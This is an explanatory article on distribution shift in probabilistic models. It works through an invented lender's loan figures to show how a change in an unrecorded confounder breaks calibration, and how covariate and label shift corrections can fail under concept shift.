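# Distribution shift when hidden causes change: why probabilistic models fail and how the change is detected

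## What a probabilistic model takes for granted

A probabilistic model uses the recorded facts about a case to estimate the probability of some outcome. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a patient will develop heart failure. Analysts fit the model to records of past cases, and its probabilities stay useful for new cases as long as the process that produces the records stays the same. When that process changes, statisticians call it distribution shift. One source of shift is a change in a hidden cause, which is something that influences the outcome but that nobody recorded. Such a change is hard to see from the records themselves. Explaining how it happens requires a little probability and causal theory, both illustrated here with numbers for an invented lender.

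### Joint and conditional distributions

The lender has 10,000 old loans on file. For each, it recorded whether the borrower had heavy debt when applying (for example, repayments above 40% of income) and whether the borrower later defaulted.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Light debt | 350 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Total | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 |

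Dividing the four inner counts by 10,000 gives the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. For example, there is a 6% chance that a randomly chosen loan went to a heavily indebted borrower who defaulted. The conditional distribution gives the probability of each outcome within a single row. Of the 3,000 heavily indebted borrowers, 600 defaulted, so the probability of default is 20% given heavy debt, compared with 5% given light debt. If X is the input and Y is the outcome, then P(Y|X) = P(X,Y)/P(X). A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between the training records and the data the model is used on.

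A model that outputs P(Y|X) has learned the 20% and the 5%. A real lender has hundreds of inputs, and most combinations of them occur once or never, so the software has to interpolate between cases, but it still estimates the same kind of number. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example, the probability of heart failure given a patient's blood pressure and other measurements, and notes that under suitable assumptions, enough data provably answers such a question. The answer is a frequency among people who happen to have those measurements, and it doesn't show what effect changing a measurement would have. In another of the paper's examples, the number of storks predicts European birth rates reasonably well, but adding storks would not raise those rates.

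### One distribution for past and future

The usual assumption behind the fitting is that cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: each is a separate draw from one fixed joint distribution, and future cases are further draws from it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out where the assumption enters. The aim of learning is a low expected error,

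R[f] = ∫ c(y, f(x)) dp(x, y),

where f is the model, c is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y, and p is the joint distribution. Nobody knows p, so the analyst minimises the average penalty on the training cases. Theorems then bound the gap between that average and R[f], provided the class of candidate models is not too rich, and the bound tightens as cases accumulate. But the p in the integral is the p that produced the training cases. If next year's cases come from somewhere else, the theorem is still true, and it concerns a quantity the lender no longer cares about. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's own illustration is a vision system that recognises cows reliably and then misses one standing on a beach.

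Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same under any reordering. The cases need not be independent. A lender unsure of the true default rate learns something about the 501st loan from the first 500, even if the order of the loans doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution, and Bayesian statisticians often start by assuming exchangeability. This still assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. If loans made after a certain date default more often, the order matters, and old and new loans are not exchangeable.

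A margin of error therefore covers only sampling error, the variation that comes from which borrowers happened to be in the file. If 600 of 3,000 heavily indebted borrowers defaulted, the textbook 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from 18.6% to 21.4%. A Bayesian who began by treating all default rates as equally likely would obtain a posterior (the distribution of belief about the rate after seeing the data) whose central 95% matches that range to within a tenth of a percentage point. With a hundred times as many loans, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but it would still estimate the rate in the population that supplied the file, even if new applicants default at 27%.

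Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, distinguish internal validity, which concerns the distribution behind the data, from external validity, which concerns some other distribution that the data did not come from. They also show what an interval for the second would look like in a simple case, the mean of a normal variable with variance one. Suppose the new distribution lies within a distance δ of the old one, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The interval becomes

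sample mean ± (z/√n + √(2δ)),

where n is the number of cases and z is about 1.96 for 95% coverage. Take δ = 0.01. With 10,000 cases the first term is about 0.02 and the second 0.14; with a million cases the first falls to 0.002 and the second is still 0.14. The catch is that the analyst has to choose δ in advance, and the old data contain no information about how far the world will move. With few cases the omission hardly matters, since, as *Calibrated inference* (2022) observes, an analyst can ignore distributional error where sampling error is much larger. A lender with thirty loans has bigger worries. The problem grows with the size of the file.

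### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among borrowers to whom a calibrated model assigns a 20% chance of default, about 20 in every 100 default, and the match holds at every other predicted probability. In symbols, P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p. A model that has learned P(Y|X) exactly is calibrated, but the converse is false. A model that assigned every applicant 9.5%, the overall default rate in the lender's file, would be perfectly calibrated on that file but useless for choosing among applicants.

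A model is calibrated with respect to a particular population, so the same model can be calibrated for one set of borrowers and badly off for another. Lenders usually check calibration by holding back some of the old loans, sorting them by stated probability and counting the defaults. This is a good test for errors of fitting, but it can't detect a change in the population because the held-back loans came from the same place as the rest. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) make this criticism of cross-validation and the bootstrap in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. These standard methods reuse one dataset to estimate how well a model will do. They assume that training and test data share a distribution, so they miss differences between training and deployment.

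### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Reasoning about a change in the population requires some account of what produces the records. This account is usually a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if forcing X to one value would give Y a different distribution from forcing X to some other value.

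Suppose that job insecurity, H, matters to the lender's borrowers, and that the arrows are

H → X, H → Y and X → Y.

People in insecure jobs tend to borrow more relative to their income, and they are also more likely to lose that income and default. Debt itself makes default more likely for anyone. The lender never asked about jobs, so H is a hidden cause. It is also a confounder, a common cause of the input and the outcome. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect of the training with that of motivation.

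A variable's direct causes are its parents in the graph, and its mechanism is the part of the process that sets it, given those parents. When the graph has no loops and includes every common cause of its variables, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ).

For the lender this is P(h, x, y) = P(h) P(x|h) P(y|h, x). The rules of probability equally allow P(y) P(x|y) P(h|x, y), or any other order. The causal order matters because of a further assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different spreads of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over from one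 to the other while P(altitude | temperature) does not. The principle is a claim about the world that no theorem of probability guarantees. *Do Finetti* (2024) traces it back to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo in 1944.

An intervention changes a mechanism from outside. The simplest kind, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x. It removes every arrow into X from the graph, since X no longer depends on its former causes, and it deletes the factor for X from the product and keeps the rest. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a softer intervention, which replaces the factor with a different one.

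The difference between observing and intervening shows up once the lender's loans are split by the variable it failed to record.

| | Insecure job | Secure job |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 1,000 loans, 40% default | 2,000 loans, 10% default |
| Light debt | 1,000 loans, 20% default | 6,000 loans, 2.5% default |

These figures add up to the first table. Among borrowers who happen to have light debt, 5% default. Now suppose that a relief scheme brought everyone's debt down to the light level and altered nothing else. The 2,000 people in insecure jobs would default at 20% and the 8,000 in secure jobs at 2.5%, which makes 600 defaults, or 6%. The general formulas are

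P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h|x) P(y|h, x) and P(y | do(x)) = Σₕ P(h) P(y|h, x),

and they differ only in the weights. One borrower in seven with light debt has an insecure job, against one in five of all borrowers. Observing light debt is partly evidence about the job. Imposing light debt on someone is no such evidence.

A mechanism can change without anyone intending to intervene on it. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues point out that tastes drift over time, and that even a carefully assembled training set may not match the setting where people use the model. An environment is a time, place or population within which the data-generating process (everything in the world that produces the records) stays the same. Austria and Switzerland are two environments, and this year's loan applicants and last year's may be two more. Moving from one environment to another is like intervening on one or more mechanisms,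 but Richens and Everitt mention selection bias, where the way cases get into the dataset changes, as a shift that does not fit naturally into this scheme.

### Two directions, one table

If we ignore jobs, the four counts in the first table fit more than one causal reading. One is that debt leads to default, X → Y. To simulate this, we would draw debt first, heavy in 30% of cases, and then default, with probability 20% for heavy debt and 5% otherwise. Another is that default leads to debt, Y → X, through penalty fees and borrowing to cover arrears. To simulate that, we would draw default first, with probability 9.5%, and then heavy debt, with probability 63.2% for defaulters and 26.5% for everyone else. Both simulations produce a heavily indebted defaulter with probability 0.06 (0.30 × 0.20 in the first, 0.095 × 0.632 in the second). The other three cells also agree, so we could not distinguish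 the two readings however many loans we observed.

They part company when somebody changes X from outside. Bring in the relief scheme again:

| Causal graph | Default rate on file | Default rate if all debt becomes light |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 9.5% | 5% |
| Y → X | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| X → Y with confounder H, as above | 9.5% | 6% |

In practice, the dates on the file rule out the middle row, because the lender recorded the debt before the default. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list temporal order among the kinds of background knowledge that can settle an arrow's direction. But that knowledge comes from outside the joint distribution, and it doesn't decide between 5% and 6%, because that choice depends on whether a confounder exists.

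A milder change shows the same asymmetry. Suppose X → Y is correct and the share of applicants with heavy debt doubles, from 30% to 60%. The default rates within each debt group stay at 20% and 5%, and the overall rate rises to 14%. To somebody who believed Y → X, both supposed mechanisms would appear to have changed, because default has become more common and the share of defaulters with heavy debt has risen from 63.2% to 85.7%. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which intervening on a cause changes one factor of the causal product and often both factors of the reversed one. Data from a second environment can therefore provide information about causal direction that data from the first lacked.

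The two-variable case illustrates a general problem. Causal theorists separate questions about what one sees, P(y|x), from questions about what follows when one acts, P(y|do(x)). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, the fitting of models to labelled examples, in the first category. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the answers to questions about interventions. With three or more variables, some causal graphs leave a distinctive pattern of independences in the data that can help identify what causes what, but inferring causal direction from that pattern requires further assumptions.

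Judea Pearl, who introduced the do notation, explains in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) that the laws of probability do not determine how one property of a distribution should change when another does. That information has to come from assumptions about which relationships stay fixed. Pearl adds that these causal assumptions have a substantial influence on the answer at any sample size, whereas the influence of a Bayesian prior tends to fade as the sample grows. Data on ten million loans would be enough to estimate the lender's 20% and 5% figures to within a small fraction of a percentage point, but would not help to choose among the three rows of the last table.

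## How a change in a hidden cause makes a correct model wrong

A model that is correct for the population it learned from can be wrong for the next one, even if every cause affects people exactly as it did before. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, by Widmer and Kubat, gives an early example from computing. A program had to learn when a machine in a cluster was overloaded, so that the machine could pass some of its work to others. The only inputs were the lengths of the queues for the processor and the disks. Whether a given queue meant overload depended on the mix of jobs running, which varied over time and was not among the inputs. Widmer and Kubat called this mix a hidden context. When it changed, so did the relation between queues and overload. A change in P(Y|X), the relation that a model learns, is called concept shift, or concept drift when it happens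 over time.

### A prediction is a weighted average

In a numerical example, the lender's file has a single input, X, which is whether the applicant missed a household bill in the past year. The outcome, Y, is still default. The hidden cause, U, is whether the applicant's employer has been cutting jobs. Job cuts make people more likely both to miss a bill and to default, so U is a confounder. A missed bill also adds a little to the risk of default directly, for instance through late fees.

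| | No job cuts (U = 0) | Job cuts (U = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all borrowers | 80% | 20% |
| Missed a bill | 20% | 70% |
| Default rate without a missed bill | 5% | 40% |
| Default rate with a missed bill | 10% | 50% |

The lender never sees these columns. It sees a group of people who missed a bill, some of whom work for firms that are cutting jobs. As with job insecurity earlier, the group's default rate is the average of the two subgroups' rates, weighted by their sizes:

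P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y|x, u) P(u|x).

This is the law of total probability, and it holds in any population. The weights come from Bayes's rule,

P(u | x) = P(x|u) P(u) / P(x).

In the training population, 14% of borrowers have both a missed bill and job cuts at work (0.7 × 0.2), and 16% have a missed bill without job cuts (0.2 × 0.8). So 30% missed a bill, and 46.7% of those face job cuts. The default rate among borrowers who missed a bill is therefore 0.533 × 10% + 0.467 × 50%, or 28.7%. Among those with no missed bill, only 8.6% face job cuts, and the same kind of weighted average gives a default rate of 8.0%. With enough loans, any sound fitting method will find these two rates. Both are correct, and the model is perfectly calibrated.

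### When job cuts spread

Then a recession comes, and the share of borrowers whose employers are cutting jobs rises from 20% to 60%. Nothing else changes. These are the counts per 10,000 borrowers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bill, job cuts | 1,400 (700 default) | 4,200 (2,100 default) |
| Missed bill, no job cuts | 1,600 (160 default) | 800 (80 default) |
| No missed bill, job cuts | 600 (240 default) | 1,800 (720 default) |
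| No missed bill, no job cuts | 6,400 (320 default) | 3,200 (160 default) |
| All borrowers | 10,000 (1,420 default) | 10,000 (3,060 default) |

The default rate in each of the first four rows is the same before and after the change, but the number of borrowers in each row is different, and the lender can't tell apart the two rows in each pair. Of the 5,000 borrowers who now have a missed bill, 2,180 (43.6%) default, but the model still predicts 28.7%. Of the 5,000 who don't, 880 (17.6%) default, and the model still predicts 8.0%.

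In the formula, P(y|x,u) is the same but P(u|x) has changed. The odds that a borrower's employer is cutting jobs rose sixfold, from 1:4 to 3:2. A missed bill is as strong a sign of job cuts as before, so the odds also rose sixfold among people who missed a bill and among those who didn't. The share facing job cuts rose from 46.7% to 84% among those who missed a bill, and from 8.6% to 36% among the rest.

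The model's forecasts reflect part of the recession's effect. More applicants now have a missed bill, so the average forecast rises from 14.2% to 18.3%, but the actual default rate rises to 30.6%. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, so it can still help a lender decide whom to check first. But a lender that approves everyone with a forecast below 15% would still approve people without a missed bill, whose forecast is 8.0% and who now default at a rate of 17.6%.

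Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study the same problem for a model trained at one hospital and used at another, where the mix of unrecorded patient groups differs. They write out the error that remains if the second hospital simply keeps the first one's model. Writing P for the old population and Q for the new one, it comes from

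Q(y|x) − P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x, u) [Q(u|x) − P(u|x)].

When U has only two values, the model's error is the difference in risk between the two hidden states times the change in the share of people in the riskier one. That is 40 points × 0.373, or 14.9 points, for people who missed a bill, and 35 points × 0.274, or 9.6 points, for people who didn't. A hidden cause therefore produces the largest errors when it strongly affects the outcome and its prevalence within a group changes a lot. If default didn't depend on job cuts once the bills were known, the difference in risk would be zero and the model would stay correct in any recession. With three or more hidden states, the errors can also cancel by chance.

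The model can fail even without confounding. Suppose people missed bills equally often whether or not their employers were cutting jobs. A missed bill would then carry no information about job cuts, and the weights would be 80% and 20%, changing to 40% and 60%. The default rate with a missed bill would still rise from 18% to 34%. The model can also fail when the outcome causes the input, as in diagnosis, where the disease produces the recorded signs. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) proves that P(Y|X) generally changes with the hidden variable's distribution in this case, even though P(Y|X) within each value of that variable does not.

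The weights can change even when job cuts stay as common as before. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the hidden cause keeps its distribution but its influence on the input changes. Suppose the local utility gives a payment holiday to people whose employers are cutting jobs, so that 30% of them miss a bill instead of 70%. A missed bill is then weaker evidence of job cuts. The true rates become 20.9% with a missed bill and 11.3% without, so the model overstates the risk for people who missed a bill and understates it for people who didn't.

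### What moved and what stayed

The recession has changed every relation that the lender can compute from its own records. The share of borrowers with a missed bill rose from 30% to 50%, and the default rate rose from 14.2% to 30.6%. Missed bills also became more common within each outcome, rising from 60.6% to 71.2% among defaulters and from 24.9% to 40.6% among borrowers who repaid. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a single change in a hidden confounder can cause all of these changes at once. The joint distribution within each hidden state, P(X,Y|U), stays fixed, but the lender would need to observe U to use it.

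Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call this confounder drift and examine what happens to causal effects under it. In their example, doctors give a treatment mostly to severe cases. If severe cases become more common, the recorded relation between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before for any given patient. Similarly, forcing one of the lender's borrowers to miss a bill would raise that person's risk of default by 5 points if their job is safe and by 10 points if their employer is cutting jobs, both before and after the recession. But the average effect over all borrowers rises from 6 points to 8, because more of them now work for employers that are cutting jobs.

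### More old loans

More records from before the recession would not help, because they would only narrow the interval around the old rate. With 1,000 loans, the 95% confidence interval for borrowers with a missed bill is 23.5% to 33.8%, and with a million it is 28.5% to 28.8%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make the same point about their two hospitals.

New loans can help correct the model once the lender has seen who repays, but simply combining them with the old loans doesn't work. A single model fitted to 10,000 loans from each period estimates the risk of default at 38.0% for borrowers with a missed bill and 12.0% for those without. These are accurate averages for the combined data, but they're wrong for both periods, and they would change with the proportions of old and new loans.

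### When pooling reverses a relation

Even the original file, from before the recession, overstates the link between missed bills and default. Borrowers who missed a bill default 20.7 percentage points more often than borrowers who didn't, but the difference is only 5 or 10 points among borrowers in the same employment situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a family of such puzzles, in which an association in a whole population falls outside the range of the associations in its parts. In Simpson's paradox itself, an association appears, disappears or reverses when the population is divided.

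The same four default rates can produce a reversal. Suppose the lender works in two towns. In Ashby, no employer is cutting jobs. In Millford, every borrower's employer is cutting jobs, but the council lets residents defer their bills, so few borrowers miss one.

| | Missed a bill | No missed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 40 of 400 default (10%) | 30 of 600 default (5%) |
| Millford | 50 of 100 default (50%) | 360 of 900 default (40%) |
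| Both towns | 90 of 500 default (18%) | 390 of 1,500 default (26%) |

Within each town, borrowers who missed a bill default more often than those who didn't, but in the pooled file they default less often. A model trained on the pooled file with the missed bill as its only input would therefore predict a lower risk for borrowers who missed one, which is wrong in both Ashby and Millford. As before, each pooled rate is an average of the two towns' rates, weighted by how many of the borrowers live in each town. Four in five of the borrowers with a missed bill live in Ashby, where hardly anyone defaults, while three in five of those without one live in Millford, where defaults are more common.

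Such reversals cannot happen if the dividing variable has no association with the input, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Lindley and Novick (1981) and Mittal (1991). If the same proportion of people had missed a bill in both towns, the pooled sign would have been right. Reversals also seem fairly rare. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009), they appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. How far that applies to real data is debatable, because real tables are not random and an analyst can divide a real population in many ways.

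*Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) compares a large study from China in February 2020 with early reports from Italy in March. The share of confirmed cases that ended in death was lower in Italy in every age group but higher overall, because the ages of the confirmed cases differed so much between the two countries. Health authorities had recorded age, so researchers could find the explanation. Without those records, a comparison of the two totals would have wrongly suggested that patients of the same age were more likely to die in Italy, and nobody could have detected the error from the data.

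Reddy and colleagues produced the reversal with a continuous outcome by simulating several environments that differed in the average level of a hidden confounder. In each environment the outcome rose with the input, but a regression fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Three training methods designed for data from changing environments behaved similarly. A regression that also received the confounder as an input did best, as expected.

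The hidden cause doesn't need separate groups, or even a different average, to flip a sign. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive the best linear predictor when a hidden variable feeds into both inputs and outcome. A one-input version shows the effect. Let U and W be independent with mean zero, let W have variance 1, and let

X = U + W and Y = X − 3U + noise.

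If U is held constant, Y always rises by one unit for each unit of X. But someone who sees only X and Y will fit a line with slope 1 − 3v/(1 + v), where v is the variance of U. With v = 0.25 the slope is +0.4, and with v = 1 it is −0.5. The equations are the same in both cases, and U still averages zero. Only its variance has changed. When U varies more, it accounts for more of the variation in X, and it moves Y in the opposite direction to X.

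### Three kinds of change

So far, every hidden state has been present in the training data. The lender's model could also fail because a new state appears or because the process that leads to default changes. Each kind of change affects a different part of the formula, and the lender can use its old data differently in each case. The table lists the recession and an invented example of each of the other two changes.

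| | Part of the formula that changes | Share with a missed bill | Default with a missed bill | Default without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | | 30% | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| Job cuts spread from 20% to 60% of borrowers | the weights P(u\|x) | 50% | 43.6% | 17.6% |
| Employers of 10% of borrowers close down | the sum gains a term | 36% | 41.5% | 9.0% |
| Lender stops rescheduling loans | the rates P(y\|x,u) | 30% | 43.0% | 12.0% |

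**A known state becomes more common.** *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) gives a formal definition of this case. For two observed variables and a discrete hidden cause, it amounts to

Pᵉ(x, y) = Σᵤ P(x, y|u) Qᵉ(u),

where e labels the environment and only Qᵉ, the distribution of the hidden cause, differs between environments. Every population is then a mixture of the same ingredients. This puts a limit on how wrong the model can be: however bad the recession gets, the default rate with a missed bill has to stay between 10% and 50%, and the rate without one between 5% and 40%. If job cuts fall back to 20%, the old model becomes correct again. Widmer and Kubat had this in mind when they designed a learning program that stored its old descriptions and tried them again when it suspected a change of context.

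In principle, one can also work out the new probabilities from the old weights and default rates, without data on new defaults. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that one can multiply each old weight by the ratio of the state's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For borrowers with a missed bill, the weight on job cuts becomes 0.467 × 3 = 1.4 and the weight on no job cuts becomes 0.533 × 0.5 = 0.267. Rescaled, these are 84% and 16%, which gives a default probability of 43.6%. The lender can't do this from its file alone, because the file contains neither the ratios nor separate default rates for the two groups. It would need another variable that carries information about job cuts.

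**A hidden state appears that was absent from training.** Suppose the employers of one borrower in ten close, and the remaining borrowers divide between job cuts and no job cuts as before. Suppose also that 90% of borrowers from closed firms miss a bill, and that they default at a rate of 80% if they do and 70% if they don't. The sum over u gains a third term, P(y|x, u = 2) P(u = 2|x), about which the old loans contain no information. Reweighting also fails, because it would require dividing by the old frequency of closures, which was zero. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every hidden state in the new population also occurred in the old one. The limits of 10% and 50% no longer hold either, since the default rate with a missed bill would be 80% if all the employers closed.

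**The outcome's own mechanism changes.** Suppose the lender stops letting struggling borrowers reschedule their payments, and every default rate in the original table goes up by half. Jobs and bills are unaffected, so the weights stay the same, but P(y|x,u) changes, and the rates for the two groups become 43.0% and 12.0%. Knowing every borrower's employment situation would protect the lender against the recession, but not against this change. Barboza and colleagues call this kind of change target drift, and give the example of a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. They use the term structural drift for cases where the outcome gains a new cause, as when a tax begins to affect demand that used to depend on price alone. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, likewise distinguish shifts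 in unobserved confounders from shifts in the target itself.

For people with a missed bill, the recession and the end of rescheduling produce almost the same default rate, 43.6% against 43.0%, but only the recession increases the number of missed bills. Barboza and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where they knew the cause of each change. They generated streams of 20,000 cases from three causal graphs, made a change every 2,000 cases, and tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning as cases arrived. Changing the confounder shifted the distribution of the inputs and reduced accuracy, more so when the relations between variables were nonlinear. Changing the outcome's mechanism usually reduced accuracy too, but didn't shift the distribution of the inputs. On one graph it reduced accuracy only slightly, apparently because the inputs included effects of the outcome,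 which indicated the outcome regardless of its cause.

The simulations confirm that accuracy can fall while the outcome's mechanism stays the same. They are a poor guide to which change is worse in practice, because the damage depends on how large a change the experimenters chose. The paper's explanation of the result is also a little careless. According to its discussion, the loss under confounder drift need not come from a change in P(y|x), but according to its own proposition, P(y|x) is exactly what the confounder can change, as it does in the lender example.

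Which kind of change has occurred depends partly on how finely the analyst defines the hidden cause. If the analyst counts a closure as a severe case of job cuts, there are only two hidden states, and the closures look like a rise in the default rate within one of them, as though the outcome's mechanism had changed. Conversely, if the analyst treats the lender's policy as another hidden cause, the end of rescheduling leaves the mechanism for default unchanged, but the policy takes a value it never had during training.

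## Covariate, label and concept shift, and the corrections each allows

Some shifts, unlike the lender's recession, leave one conditional distribution fixed. An analyst can then correct the model using only inputs from the new population, before anyone knows who will default. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that two such shifts have received particular attention because they make the correction tractable. Both corrections are sound when their assumptions hold. In the recession, where they don't, one correction forecasts a default rate of 18.3% and the other about 70%, while the actual rate is 30.6%.

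### What each type keeps fixed

The rules of probability split the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

In covariate shift, the inputs' distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, the outcome's distribution P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, whether or not the other distributions do. Label shift usually causes concept shift too, because P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x) depends on how common the outcome is. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic even if the disease still produces the same symptoms.

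Reddy and colleagues match these types with causal graphs in which a hidden cause, U, changes its distribution.

| Graph | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| U → X → Y | P(X), and usually P(Y) and P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X): covariate shift |
| U → Y → X | P(Y), and usually P(X) and P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y): label shift |
| U → X and U → Y | all four can change | only P(X,Y\|U), which nobody can observe |

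In the top row, U adds no information about default once the missed bill is known, so a change in how common U is does not change P(Y|X). The same argument with X and Y exchanged shows that P(X|Y) does not change in the middle row.

Some researchers use the names more loosely. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, call any change in P(Y) a label shift, and acknowledge that this slightly abuses the term. The recession is a covariate shift, a label shift and a concept shift in the loose sense, but only a concept shift in the strict sense, so neither correction applies.

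### Weighting the old loans

Under covariate shift, the old file has the right default rates but the wrong mix of borrowers. Importance weighting corrects the mix. With p for the old distribution, q for the new one and c for the penalty on a wrong forecast,

Σ q(x, y) c(y, f(x)) = Σ p(x, y) [q(x)/p(x)] c(y, f(x)),

provided that q(y|x) = p(y|x). The analyst can therefore estimate the error on new cases from old ones by counting each old case q(x)/p(x) times, and can fit the model to the weighted cases. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) credits the idea to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

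The lender needs only the share of new applicants with a missed bill, which has risen from 30% to 50%. Each old loan with a missed bill gets the weight 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The 3,000 loans with a missed bill then count as 5,000, of which 1,433 defaulted, and the other 7,000 also count as 5,000, of which 400 defaulted. The total is 1,833 defaults in 10,000 loans, or 18.3%.

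The unweighted model already gave this average forecast. Weighting changes the number of borrowers in each group but leaves the groups' default rates at 28.7% and 8.0%. In the recession those rates rose to 43.6% and 17.6%, so the assumption that P(Y|X) stays constant failed. Weighting also leads us to overestimate the model's accuracy. The mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) is 0.113 on the old loans. The weighted estimate for the new borrowers is 0.139, but the actual figure is 0.211.

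Even under true covariate shift, a model that gets every group's default rate right gains nothing from refitting. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to get them all right. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation between debt and default fits best where most of the old borrowers were, and weighting moves the best fit to where most of the new ones are.

With hundreds of inputs, nobody can directly count the share of cases with each combination of values. A common method, which *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) includes in its comparisons, trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and uses its odds to set the weights. In a mix of 10,000 old and 10,000 new borrowers, 5,000 of the 8,000 with a missed bill are new. The odds that a borrower with a missed bill is new are therefore 5 to 3, which gives the same weight of 1.67 as before.

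Large weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. If only 1% of old borrowers had missed a bill and 50% of new ones had, each of those 100 old loans would count 50 times, and by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the file of 10,000 would carry about as much information as 396 equally weighted loans. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising every weight to a power below one. A square root, for example, would turn 50 into about 7. This reduces the variance but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected, and the best power depends on facts that the analyst doesn't know. Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

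### Solving for the new default rate

Under label shift, the analyst can use the inputs to estimate how common the outcome has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia predictor on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the program suddenly flags 5% of patients. Some flags are wrong and some cases go unflagged, so 5% is not the new rate of pneumonia, but the analyst can estimate that rate by measuring how often the program makes each kind of mistake on the old records.

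Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs three conditions. P(X|Y) must be the same in both populations, every outcome in the new population must have occurred in the training data, and the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible. The confusion matrix records how often each prediction occurs with each true outcome. With two outcomes, it is invertible if the classifier flags defaulters at a different rate from people who repay. The classifier may otherwise be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated.

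A classifier's output depends only on the inputs. So if P(X|Y) hasn't changed, the classifier flags the same fraction of defaulters as before, and the same fraction of everyone else. Writing ŷ for its prediction,

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

We can estimate p(ŷ, y) from the old data and q(ŷ) from the new, unlabelled cases. With k possible outcomes, this gives k equations in k unknown weights.

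To apply this to the lender, let the missed bill itself serve as the classifier, predicting default for anyone who missed one. The old file gives this confusion matrix:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default (missed a bill) | 0.086 | 0.214 |
| Predicted repayment (no missed bill) | 0.056 | 0.644 |

The classifier therefore flags 60.6% of defaulters and 24.9% of people who repay. It now flags 50% of applicants, so the new default rate q must satisfy

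0.500 = 0.606 q + 0.249 (1 − q),

which gives q = 70.3% with unrounded figures. The weights are 4.95 for defaulted loans and 0.35 for repaid ones. Reweighting the old file with them raises the forecasts to 85% for borrowers with a missed bill and 55% for those without. The true rates are 43.6% and 17.6%, so the lender would have done better to leave the model alone.

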